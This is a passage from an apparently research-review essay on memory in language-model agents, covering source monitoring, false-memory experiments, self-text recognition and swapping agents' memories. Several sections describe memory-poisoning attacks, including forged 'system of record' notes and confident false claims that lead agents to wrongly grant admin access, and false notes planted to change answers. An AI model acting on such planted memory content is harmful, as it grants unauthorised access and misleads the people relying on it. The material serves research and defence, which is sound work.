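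| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "A user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Forged "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "A user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confident the wording is and not to the source. The claim about wording is well supported. Changing "states" to "thinks" while keeping the same source reduced wrongful grants to zero in all five models. An agent with a false budget figure also ignored the stated source, though some of the weaker models ignored "probably" there too.

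The second half is less certain. A model that treated the flat statement as fully reliable would already grant 81 percent of the requests, so naming an impressive source could hardly raise the figure. Only a weak source could visibly change it, and "a user states" did lower Haiku's figure to 47 percent. Sonnet also made no wrongful grants when given the original message from the word-for-word store, although that message stated flatly that Alice's clearance was now admin, presumably because Sonnet treated the statement as only a user's claim. The other four models granted 72 percent of the requests even with the original message.

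The word "reportedly" marks a claim as secondhand. Four of the five models treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly like the same sentence without "reportedly", and Llama came close. In the explanations Kwon read for the wrongful grants, GPT-4o mini and Llama never treated the word as a reason for doubt. Sonnet pointed out in 18 of 19 cases that nobody had verified the claim, but granted the request anyway. Sonnet would therefore seem good at source monitoring if a test asked it about the source, but poor at it if the test measured its decisions.

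Stronger models seem to make fewer errors. Across three hearsay wordings, including "reportedly," GPT-4o mini wrongly granted 54 percent of requests on average and Sonnet 37 percent. The newer GPT-5.4 granted 5 percent.

The problem can arise even when no one lies. Kwon also built conversations in which Alice had been an admin but later lost the role. If the agent's store never received the correction, the agent wrongly granted 69 percent of requests with mem0 and 75 percent with LangMem. If the correction came up in the same conversation, it granted none.

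When Kwon told the extraction model to keep any doubt or attribution in the original remark, wrongful grants based on hearsay fell from 45 to 10 percent. Giving the agent a reliable staff directory to check the note against eliminated these wrongful grants. But anyone who can write to the store can still defeat the improved extraction with a confident lie.

The bookkeeping agent could turn "I think the café has paid" into "The café has paid" in its notes. If the owner later asks how it knows, the agent can truthfully answer that it read this in its notes. That answer is consistent with everything in its memory store, but it doesn't help the owner decide whether to send a reminder.

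### Stored labels and inferred sources

Software can avoid much of this by recording the source of each note. SurrealDB's *Mental model* page describes a memory system whose extracted records link to their source and include a field for how far to trust it. With such labels, the bookkeeping agent could score perfectly on the 100-email test.

The agent would get that score by reading the label, without judging the email. Changing the label from "owner" to "agent" would probably change its answer too, even though the email is the same. The forged "system of record" in Kwon's experiment shows how little protection there is against a false label. A person who infers the source has no label to read. She relies on the memory's content and her other memories, which is why lookalikes misled Henkel and Franklin's subjects.

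A tester can change the labels on an agent's notes to find out whether the agent relies on them. If swapping the labels on two notes also swaps the answers, the agent is reading the labels. If d′ stays above zero after the tester deletes all the labels, the agent must be using something else, perhaps the style or topic of an email.

If Ranjan and colleagues had deleted the conversation and left only a list of completed pairs, with no blanks, the models would still have had a clue about which pairs they had completed. They rated those pairs as more closely related than the supplied ones, by 12.8 points on a 100-point scale, so a model could infer that an obvious partner for "table" was probably its own choice. This would be a real inference about the source, fairly close to what Johnson and Raye describe. But it would rely on what such models tend to write, so a second copy that had never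 seen the pairs before could make it just as well.

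## False memory experiments

People who lose track of where a memory came from can remember something that never happened. Psychologists deliberately produce such false memories and use them as evidence of how memory works. Someone who replayed a stored recording might lose details but wouldn't add new ones that fit the scene. Researchers have recently tried similar experiments on language models, and some have found human-like errors.

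### Three ways to produce a false memory

The simplest method uses word lists. In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) revived an experiment that James Deese had published in 1959, now called the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) procedure. People study words such as "bed," "rest" and "awake," which are all related to a word missing from the list, called the critical lure (in this case, "sleep").

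People recalled the lure 40 percent of the time immediately after hearing a 12-word list, and 55 percent of the time in a second experiment with 15-word lists. On a later recognition test, they accepted 81 percent of the lures from lists they had already tried to recall and 72 percent of those from other lists. When they gave "remember" or "know" answers for the lists they had already tried to recall, they claimed to remember 58 percent of the lures and 57 percent of the words they had heard.

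One explanation is that people retain the gist of a list better than its exact words, and "sleep" fits the gist. Another is that people think of "sleep" while hearing the list and later mistake the thought for a word they heard, an error of reality monitoring. In both accounts, people rebuild the list partly from its meaning.

The second method varies the information people get after an event. In 1978 Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed students slides of a red Datsun at an intersection with either a stop sign or a yield sign. A later question mentioned one of the signs as a known part of the scene. The students then picked the slide they thought they had seen. They chose correctly 75 percent of the time when the question had named the right sign, but 41 percent when it had named the wrong one. Loftus and her colleagues concluded that people build later information into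 their memory of the original scene.

Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza objected in 1985 that the original memory might be intact. A student who never noticed the sign, or who trusts the experimenter, will pick the sign mentioned in the question. McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore removed the suggested item from the final test. People who saw a hammer and then read about a screwdriver had to choose between a hammer and a wrench. Misled subjects were right 72 percent of the time, and subjects who had not been misled were right 75 percent of the time, so the misleading text had done little damage to memory of the hammer.

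The third method implants a memory of a whole event. In a 1995 study, Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 adults four short stories about their childhoods. Three were true and came from relatives. The fourth was invented and described getting lost in a shopping mall at about age five, crying, and being helped by an elderly woman. The subjects remembered 68 percent of the true events. Seven of the 24 said they remembered the false one at least partly, and six still did in later interviews.

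*Current state of 'lost in the mall'*, a review of this research, describes follow-up experiments by Ira Hyman and colleagues. In one, 51 students heard about invented mishaps such as spilling a punch bowl at a wedding. None recalled the false event in the first interview, but 17.6 percent did in the second and 25.4 percent in the third. A reconstructive account predicts this growth, since each attempt to picture the scene supplies details that can later be mistaken for memories. But some subjects may have believed their parents without remembering the event, and others may have recalled a real occasion that resembled the story.

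### Word lists for language models

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave the DRM test to six open models. The first message contained 12 word lists, and each of the next 168 asked whether one particular word had been on any of them. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning in writing first. The researchers repeated the test with 30 variations of the prompt. They took their lists from a human study in which people accepted 70 percent of the lures.

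A few months later, *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) tried to replicate seven effects from human memory research, mostly with GPT-4.1. For the DRM test, the model studied 120 words from eight lists, then labeled 48 words old or new. It recognized every studied word, immediately and after some arithmetic problems.

The table gives the share of words that each model wrongly accepted. The last two rows come from Cao and colleagues.

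| Model | Critical lures | Other new words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2 7B accepted lures most often but showed no DRM effect, because it accepted unrelated words just as often. Gemma 2 9B showed the clearest effect. The three larger models that de Langis and colleagues tested made almost no errors.

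Cao and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's result as highly consistent with the human effect, but the result is tiny. Each test contained eight lures from studied lists, and GPT-4.1 accepted an average of about 0.9 lures per test. That is about half a word more than the 0.4 it would have accepted at its error rate for other new words.

The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, capable models rejected at least 88 percent of the lures, while people accept most of them. The remaining difference between the studies could come from the model, from asking about one word per message instead of a whole list, or from the prompt. Neither study varied these factors separately. Cao and colleagues told the models to act as participants in a memory experiment, which might have encouraged GPT-4.1 to imitate human mistakes, although two small models with the same prompt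 made no such mistakes. Prompt wording can matter, since de Langis and colleagues found that changing only the prompt sometimes reversed which of two models did better on their tasks.

The low error rates have a simple explanation. As in the reality monitoring tests, the models could still refer to the original material.

Another of Cao and colleagues' experiments produced far more false recognition. GPT-4.1 studied 980 pairs of made-up object and location names. Some names appeared in only one pair and others in as many as 20. The model then had to tell the studied pairs from new combinations of the same names. It accepted 16.9 percent of the new combinations when each name had appeared once and 52.5 percent when each had appeared 20 times. It still recognized at least 97 percent of the studied pairs throughout.

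People make this error too. In a 1983 experiment by Lynne Reder and Brian Ross, false acceptances rose from 9 to 22 percent as the number of facts per item went from one to four. Because the names were nonsense, GPT-4.1 can't have learned the associations in training. It seems to have accepted pairs whose parts were familiar, even though the full list was available to it. However, its false acceptances also rose from 12.7 to 64.9 percent during the test, so some of the errors came from the growing length of the conversation.

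### When the search makes the mistake

An agent that no longer has a list in its context window has to search for it, and the search itself can produce the DRM error. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) encoded 24 DRM lists with an embedding model, which produces the numerical encodings that similarity search compares. They set the similarity cut-off so that the system accepted no unrelated words, but it still accepted 14 of the 24 lures (58.3 percent). They note that this is close to the human figure of 55 percent, but that figure is for recall. The system's task was more like recognition, in which Roediger and McDermott's subjects falsely recognized 72 to 81 percent of the lures.

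In *The Price of Meaning* (2026), the same researchers give a short proof of why a stricter cut-off doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the store scores a word's encoding x with a linear function f and accepts the word if f(x) is at least τ. Suppose also that the encoding of "sleep", c, is a weighted average of the encodings of the studied words:

c = Σ aᵢxᵢ, where every aᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ aᵢ = 1

Because f is linear, f(c) = Σ aᵢf(xᵢ). If every studied word scores at least the cut-off τ, their weighted average does too, so the store accepts "sleep". Any cut-off that rejects "sleep" also rejects at least one studied word. Real lures are only approximately averages of the studied words, but the result still holds if the difference is small and the studied words score well above the cut-off.

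They also ran the same lists through other kinds of memory. A store that linked entries in a graph accepted 20.8 percent of the lures. Keyword search and a language model that could read the list accepted none. A developer could therefore turn this human-like error on or off by changing the search method. A model that reads the retrieved text can also check whether the lure "sleep" is there.

### False details in an agent's notes

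The closest equivalent of Loftus's misleading question is a false note in an agent's memory store. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that added false information to agents' memories before the agents answered multiple-choice questions on technical subjects. This changed 82 of 1,064 answers. On cybersecurity questions, Phi3-14b, a small open model, changed 34 percent of its answers, while GPT-5.4-Mini changed none.

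False notes can also arise without an attacker. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu et al., 2026), a benchmark first released in November 2025, tests where in the process this happens. The researchers wrote long conversations between an assistant and 20 simulated users, with 14,948 facts that a memory system should store and 3,467 questions about them. They checked each system's notes after every session to tell whether a wrong answer began with a bad note, a missed update or a mistake in answering.

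In some conversations, the assistant says something false about the user, and the user doesn't respond to it. In one example, the assistant says it remembers that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The friends are actually Linda and Joseph, but the system stores "Mark." This resembles the stop sign experiment, except that the assistant supplies the misinformation itself.

These are the main results for four of the six systems on the shorter version of the test:

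| System | Facts stored | False details kept out | Updates correct | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 35.3% |

MemOS did best overall. One of the organizations behind the benchmark, MemTensor, also develops MemOS, so an independent replication would be useful.

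Memobase kept out the most false details but also stored the fewest true ones. Mem0 did the same on a longer version of the test, in which Chen and colleagues padded the conversations with irrelevant material, keeping out 87.7 percent of the false details but storing only 3.2 percent of the facts. A system that stores almost nothing will rarely store anything false, so a low rate of false memories is meaningful only alongside the rate of true ones.

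Most of the updating errors were omissions. The systems missed 37 to 94 percent of the changes they should have recorded but made a wrong change in fewer than 2 percent of cases. If a user's health gets worse and the note still reads "good," the agent will confidently report something that used to be true. Between 15 and 30 percent of the final answers were wrong or invented, and another 18 to 35 percent were missing because the system lacked the information.

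These mistakes happen when software turns a conversation into notes, a step that also tends to drop hedges and speakers' names. The model that later reads the notes may report them perfectly.

### Shared false memories in groups of agents

The "Mandela effect" is a false memory shared by many people. It is named after the widespread belief that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s, although he died in 2013. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in 13 models using 4,838 multiple-choice questions.

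Each model first answered alone. It then joined a discussion in which other agents argued for a particular wrong answer, and it answered again with the discussion still in view. In a separate condition, the experimenters condensed the discussion to a short summary and asked the question later, giving the model only the summary. The table shows how many of a model's originally correct answers became wrong:

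| Model | During the discussion | Later, from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 21.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 85.1% |

An agent that changes its answer during a discussion may just be going along with the group, as people do. GPT-5 seems to have mostly done this, since it gave few wrong answers once the discussion was gone. The general decline probably occurred because the summary was less persuasive than the full discussion, or easier for the model to overrule. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to "memory decay", but a summary in the context window doesn't decay.

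Claude 3.5 Haiku continued to give wrong answers. Although this looks more like a changed memory, only the agent's notes had changed. Without the summary, the model would have been as likely to answer correctly as at the start. It may have been deferring to the summary much as it had deferred to the group.

Using McCloskey and Zaragoza's method, the experimenters could replace the group's wrong answer in the list of choices with a new wrong one. An agent that now chooses correctly still has access to the right answer. The experimenters could also ask separately what is true and what the group said, since an agent that has only deferred to the group might answer the two questions differently.

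These questions were about general knowledge, so no agent was misremembering anything it had done or witnessed. A closer parallel would have several agents take part in the same event, let one of them describe it falsely, and then ask the others what happened.

Xu and colleagues also tested groups in which agents played roles such as an expert and a doubter who is eventually persuaded. They emphasize that GPT-5's share of changed answers fell from 31.0 to 1.7 percent in these groups, but they also report that it answered 39.3 percent of all questions wrongly in the later test. It started with 17.6 percent wrong, and losing 1.7 percent of its correct answers could raise that only to about 19 percent. Either one of the figures is wrong or they cover different questions.

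Newer models are still susceptible to false claims from other agents. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made up 540 claims about things that don't exist. When asked directly, the models accepted between 0 and 9.1 percent of them. The models then spent ten rounds exchanging messages, keeping notes and searching a simulated web, with one agent in six promoting the false claim. By the end, GPT-5.5 accepted 50.4 percent and Claude Opus 5 accepted 39.9 percent, averaged over three network layouts.

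In a further experiment with two smaller models, Yu and colleagues silenced the promoter after round 5. By round 10, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point. The false articles still online and the agents' own notes could both have sustained the belief. But the researchers measured whether agents accepted a claim, not whether they reported remembering anything. An agent that reads several articles about a fictitious product and concludes that it exists has been misinformed, but it hasn't formed a false memory.

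### From similar errors to similar remembering

It is tempting to treat human-like errors as a sign of human-like memory. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), a paper on false content in agents' memories, compares it to the misinformation effect and to failures of source monitoring in people. The paper concludes only that agents share these vulnerabilities. A stronger argument would run as follows:

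1. Human remembering is reconstructive.
2. Reconstruction leaves characteristic errors.
3. This agent makes those errors.
4. Therefore, this agent remembers as humans do.

The first two premises are well supported, although 17 of the 24 people in the shopping mall study never adopted the false story. Whether the third is true depends on the agent and the test. It is false for the larger models on DRM lists, but plausible for GPT-4.1 with recombined pairs and for several products in HaluMem.

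Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Flu causes fever, but a patient with a fever may have something else. How much the errors support the conclusion depends on how likely they would be without human-like remembering. Let E be the errors, R the hypothesis that the agent remembers as humans do, and N the hypothesis that it doesn't. By Bayes' rule:

P(R | E) / P(N | E) = [P(E | R) / P(E | N)] × [P(R) / P(N)]

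If the errors are about as likely under N as under R, the fraction in square brackets on the left is close to 1, so the errors hardly change the odds.

The experiments give good reason to expect these errors under N. Software that condenses conversations into notes produces false details and outdated facts. Similarity search wrongly matches "sleep" to a list of words about sleep, which requires no experience of the list. Models also learn from human writing, including accounts of these experiments, so a model may imitate a typical participant's mistakes, or recognize a famous list and avoid them. Newly written lists would reduce this problem, as the nonsense names did in the experiment with pairs.

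A defender could reply that human memory may also work by summary and similarity. Barman and colleagues similarly argue that people and machines make the same errors because both organize information by meaning. They may be right, in which case the shared errors would be evidence of a shared mechanism. But their system had no past to remember, and an agent given a copy of another agent's store would be prone to the same false memories. The errors may therefore show how a system processes its records, but they can't establish whose past the records describe.

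Comparing results list by list could still narrow down the mechanism. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott's *Norms for word lists that create false memories* reports that 36 DRM lists differed greatly in how many people they fooled. If the lists that fool the most people also fooled a model most often, the resemblance would be harder to dismiss as a coincidence. A tester would then have to check whether similarity between the words predicts the same ranking.

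### Does an agent without errors only retrieve?

The converse argument is also appealing. If human remembering leaves errors, then an agent that never makes them must be looking things up.

People with highly superior autobiographical memory are a useful test of this idea. They can recall details of ordinary days from decades ago with considerable accuracy. *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory* (LePort, Stark and colleagues, 2016) found that they recalled about as many events from the previous week as other people did, but did better for events from a month, a year and ten years ago. In a surprise test a month later, their accounts of the same week were remarkably consistent. These results alone might suggest that they have a kind of internal diary.

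In 2013, Lawrence Patihis and colleagues tested 20 people with highly superior autobiographical memory and found that they formed false memories too. In the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task, they falsely recognized words that were related to a studied list but not on it, as the comparison group did. They were also as likely as the comparison group to report having seen news footage of a plane crash, though no such footage exists. After reading misleading descriptions of a slideshow, they made more errors overall than the comparison group. Patihis and colleagues suggest that these people reconstruct their abundant and mostly accurate memories through the same fallible process as everyone else.

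High accuracy about the past is therefore compatible with reconstruction. These people do make errors, so they don't fully refute the argument that an agent that makes none lacks genuine memory. But avoiding an error on a particular test doesn't imply a lack of memory. The 17 people who rejected the shopping mall story weren't retrieving stored records of their childhoods, and a reconstructive system could also avoid errors by checking its results carefully.

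Saying that an agent "only retrieves" draws a misleading contrast with people, because human remembering involves retrieval too. *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, a systematic review, concludes that extraordinary retrieval is part of what distinguishes people with HSAM. An agent with a perfect score on a DRM list may well have reread the list, but the agent's log is better evidence of that than the score.

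## Whether agents recognize their own past actions

Comparing how an agent treats its own past with how it treats a stranger's past, written in the same form, is a more direct test than looking for false memories. The bookkeeping agent's store might hold two notes with the same layout, one about an invoice it sent to the café and one about an invoice another company's agent sent to a bakery. A tester could remove the names and check whether the agent can tell which invoice it sent and, if it can't, whether it still acts on the two notes differently.

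### Asking a model what it wrote

Researchers have mostly studied an easier version of the question, in which a model has to pick out text it generated. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that ten models mostly failed at this. When asked which of the ten had written a passage, they did little better than chance.

Other studies had found good recognition. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, trace the disagreement to how researchers test recognition. They tested between 13 and 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models did better when choosing between two texts than when judging one, and better when the text appeared in the user's message than when it appeared as the model's own earlier turn. Accuracy was near chance when models judged a single text shown as an earlier turn, which is the closest of these formats to asking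 an agent about its past.

Much of the success came from a shortcut, because models tend to pick the text they judge to be better as their own. They were nearly always right when the other text came from a much weaker model, and they fell below chance when it came from a much stronger one. Quality doesn't explain all of the success, though, because St. Amand and colleagues estimate that 21 of 23 model configurations would still beat chance, 17 of them clearly, on pairs of texts by equally rated models.

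Similar cues affect agents. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models' claims to have written the earlier turns of an agent's transcript vary with whether the task succeeded and with incidental formatting.

People use such shortcuts too ("that's too clumsy to be mine"), and they can be right without remembering having written anything.

### More certain about its own text

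A model can also treat its own text differently without anyone asking about it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how certain models were about the next token while they read various texts. Their measure is output entropy:

H = −Σ pᵥ ln pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the probability the model assigns to token v, and the sum runs over every token in its vocabulary. If the model assigns one token a probability of 1, H is 0. If it assigns two tokens a probability of 1/2 each, H is ln 2, or about 0.69.

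G. and Lindsey had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read its own answers to 20 prompts and those of four other instruction-tuned models. Llama's entropy was clearly lower on its own answers. The gap was largest when the answers appeared in the assistant's turn, but it remained when they were in the user's turn or in plain text.

To test whether Llama's answers were just easy to predict, G. and Lindsey had all five models read one another's answers. Each model's entropy was lowest when it read its own text.

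The base model, which is the same network before instruction tuning, showed almost no gap. Versions of another model, OLMo-3 32B, from several stages of training suggest when the gap appears. After training on example answers, the model was more certain about its own text only when that text appeared in the assistant's turn. After training on preferences between answers, the effect spread to the other two formats. Models with about 2 billion parameters didn't show the effect.

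Part of the explanation is surprise. The surprise of a token, S, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model had given that token. G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a fixed text and compared the entropy before (H) and after (H′). The results roughly fit a line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

When a model samples from its own probabilities, the average surprise equals H, so S − H measures how much more surprising a token was than expected. The number a was positive and similar in every condition, so a surprising token left the model less certain about what follows. The number β was close to zero for the base model and for plain text but strongly negative in a chat, where the model became more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

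A model's own text contains few surprises for it, so the model's entropy stays low. When G. and Lindsey also pushed the model's internal activity toward the pattern associated with high surprise, entropy rose, so surprise seems to cause the higher entropy rather than just correlate with it.

This is recognition only in a weak sense. The run of Llama that read the answers was connected to the run that wrote them only through the text, so any other copy of Llama would have been in the same position. Low entropy marks text that the model would be likely to write, which can help separate Llama's text from Qwen's but not one Llama agent's past from another's. If two furniture makers used bookkeeping agents built on the same model, the other agent's notes would be about as predictable to each agent as its own.

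### An answer the model disowned

G. and Lindsey also studied what a model was about to say, which is closer to memory of an action. When they asked it to "think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", the instruction-tuned Llama mostly chose the same few foods across 50 runs, while the base model's choices varied much more. The instruction-tuned model seems to settle on a topic before it writes the first word.

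They then disrupted the plan with a prefill, text that someone else inserts at the start of a model's answer. When the prefill was "Haggis is", the instruction-tuned model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher after the open question about food than after a request to describe haggis. The base model showed the opposite pattern.

Researchers told a model to answer a question and then say whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. When there was no prefill or other interference, the model picked a food by itself and correctly reported that nobody had prefilled its answer.

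The researchers then altered the intermediate results in the model's key-value cache, replacing the entries for the user's question with entries from a run in which the user had asked about haggis. The text of the conversation didn't change, but the model now reported that an answer it had written was a prefill. This worked in all eight subject areas they tried, though the timing that worked differed between areas.

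They could also produce the opposite error. In five areas where the model reliably noticed real prefills, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When the cache entries matched the inserted topic, that probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intention alongside the question and later compares the answer with that intention. But the stored state may not be an intention, because the replaced entries also represent the question. If the cache now represents a request for haggis and the answer is about pizza, a model could detect the mismatch without a stored plan. The experiment does establish that the verdict depends on something besides the visible words.

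That something isn't the mechanism behind the low entropy. Replacing the entries changed the verdict even when the answer was already complete, so the model apparently makes the comparison only when it needs to report. G. and Lindsey also split the effect of the replacement into two parts. The part along the model's internal representations of entropy and surprise left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the whole effect. A tester therefore can't assume that an agent reports accurately on its own text because it is more certain about that text, or that it is more certain because its reports are accurate.

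### "Did you mean to say that?"

Lindsey (2026) ran a similar experiment on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The model reads a sentence and has to say what word comes to mind. The experimenter inserts an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, then asks whether the model meant to say it. The model normally replies that it was an accident.

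Lindsey then planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier activity. He recorded the model's internal activity when someone asked it about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. He added the resulting pattern while the model processed the sentence, before the inserted answer. The model then tended to accept "bread" as intended and made up a reason why the word had occurred to it.

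Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Planting an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, so the disturbance alone can't explain the result. Planting the right word only while the model was processing the question about its answer didn't have the same effect either. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested.

This experiment is less open to the objection about haggis because it left the original sentence in place, and Lindsey checked how well the model could still copy that sentence word for word. But planting "bread" may have made the sentence seem partly about bread, which would make the word a natural response. Lindsey acknowledges that the model could be consulting anything from its reading of the sentence to a finished plan.

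Either way, the model used a trace of its earlier processing to decide whether a word was its own. In these studies, this comes closest to the memory trace that Martin and Deutscher required. The trace was also easy to fake, since the model treated a word it never chose as its own.

Both experiments concern traces within a single conversation, and an ordinary external store doesn't preserve those traces. When the bookkeeping agent's April 2 session ends, the software discards the cache, and with it the internal state in which the model produced the request to send the invoice. Only text remains, such as the entry the agent reads on April 20, "April 2: emailed March invoice to café".

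Saving the full transcript would be of limited help, because a second copy of the model could rebuild most of the first copy's state from it equally well. Traces of that state might help an agent notice a sentence that someone inserted into its conversation, but they wouldn't show whether it or the second copy had sent the email. G. and Lindsey note that they didn't test agents, whose context windows mix their own words with large amounts of text from tools and documents.

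### Another agent's memories

Because an agent's memory store is only text, researchers can give one agent's past to another and see what changes. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind in a simulated social network. Fifty agents running the same model exchanged messages and wrote their own memories. Each had a persona, a fixed description of its character. In one version, the researchers added another agent with a strongly authoritarian persona.

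They later took saved copies of twenty ordinary agents and replaced their memories with the authoritarian agent's, but left their personas alone. Each copy then completed 40 tasks that yielded 105 measures of personality and behavior. Alisch and colleagues combined these into a distance from the average ordinary agent, scaled so that the authoritarian agent's most extreme result was 1:

| Persona | Memories | Average distance |
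|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

The new memories therefore moved the recipients about 59 percent of the way toward the donor, calculated as (0.604 − 0.187) / (0.898 − 0.187). Changing only the persona had nearly as large an effect. Distance from the average alone doesn't show the direction of the change, but in a plot of the same measures, the recipients also fall between the ordinary agents and the donor.

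All twenty pairs used the same donor, simulated world and model. The researchers also made the donor about as unusual as they could, and its memories probably contain a lot of its extreme character. Swapping the memories of two ordinary agents might change much less.

Alisch and colleagues also put agents with swapped pasts back into the running network, this time moving the conversation history along with the memories. One swapped agent, Leonard, had often exchanged messages with an agent named Mary. After the swap, the account that received Leonard's past sent 1,148 messages in 24 hours, compared with 53 when the researchers left it alone, and 37 percent of them went to Leonard's former partners. Mary stopped writing to Leonard's old account and began writing to the new one. The old account, now with the other swapped agent's past, still replied to Mary's public posts because the swap hadn't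 changed whom it followed.

### Records from another model

In that study, the donor and recipient ran on the same model. Other experiments in 2026 moved records between different models, as happens whenever a developer replaces the model but keeps the records.

The closest to a comparison of one's own notes with a stranger's is Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each took notes on 48 invented histories and then answered questions from its own notes and from the other model's:

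| Reader | Own notes | Other model's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |

Llama scored 9.9 points higher with Qwen's notes than with its own, while Qwen lost 13.3 points with Llama's. Averaged over both readers, models answered 42.4 percent correctly with their own notes and 40.7 percent with the other model's, so having written the notes gave hardly any advantage. The results depended on which model took better notes. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6 percent of the required evidence and Llama's kept 64.5 percent. Most wrong answers came from information the writer had left out, and rewriting the notes in the reader's style didn't help, although that test was incomplete. When both models filled in records with fixed fields instead of writing freely, changing the writer made almost no difference.

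Neither model had taken part in the histories, so only the notes were their own. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, studied agents in the middle of a task. One model began to fix a software problem and another took over, either with the full record of the first model's work or with only the edited files. The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged over several points at which the switch took place:

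| Model that took over | Working alone from the start | With the other model's record | With only its edited files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, from the weaker Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from the weaker Luna | 83.7% | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, from the stronger Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from the stronger Sol | 63.6% | 81.0% | 75.4% |

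A weaker model's record held the stronger model back, though only slightly for Opus, and a stronger model's record helped the weaker one. If the models had discounted a record because it came from another model, including it would have made little difference.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *New Model, Old Habits* that models also pick up habits from such records. In a shopping task, the small Qwen3.5-4B usually searched with short queries, but it wrote more detailed ones after inheriting the history of the larger Qwen3.5-27B. In one example, it bought the right item with the inherited history and the wrong one otherwise, although both histories listed the same correct earlier purchases. When the larger model inherited the smaller one's history, it mentioned the budget and checked its work less often, almost as rarely as the smaller model did. The effect on success remained when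 Choi and colleagues compared only histories with the same earlier successes and failures. Summarizing the history weakened the transfer of habits, presumably because a summary omits most of the examples.

A new model may also claim a past without acting on it. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same persona and the same three first-person memories, such as refusing a manager's request to skip a verification step. None of the models had done these things. The researchers then put the models in workplace scenarios where someone pressed them to break a rule.

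All three models expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, even without the persona and memories. Under pressure, they complied in 93.8, 94.5 and 97.1 percent of cases. Two of the three differences between models were statistically significant, one barely. The persona and memories together raised compliance by 5.8 points in Gemma 4 31B and had no clear effect in the other two. Kang and colleagues also told the models that their underlying system had changed but their identity had not, which made no significant difference.

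### Acting on a history and owning it

Agents clearly act on pasts that aren't theirs, but that doesn't mean they treat those pasts as their own. A bookkeeper who takes over a predecessor's files will keep to the same routines, honor the same discounts and perhaps even copy the tone of the letters, but he won't think he wrote the letters himself. The reverse can also happen. Patient R.B. recalled events from his own life that didn't feel like his.

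Alisch and colleagues would have needed another condition to separate influence from ownership, one in which the recipients received the same memories labeled as someone else's diary. If the diary had shifted the recipients just as far, the 59 percent would reflect how strongly a model responds to any text it reads. The habits that Choi and colleagues observed could have the same explanation, because language models readily imitate examples in their context window.

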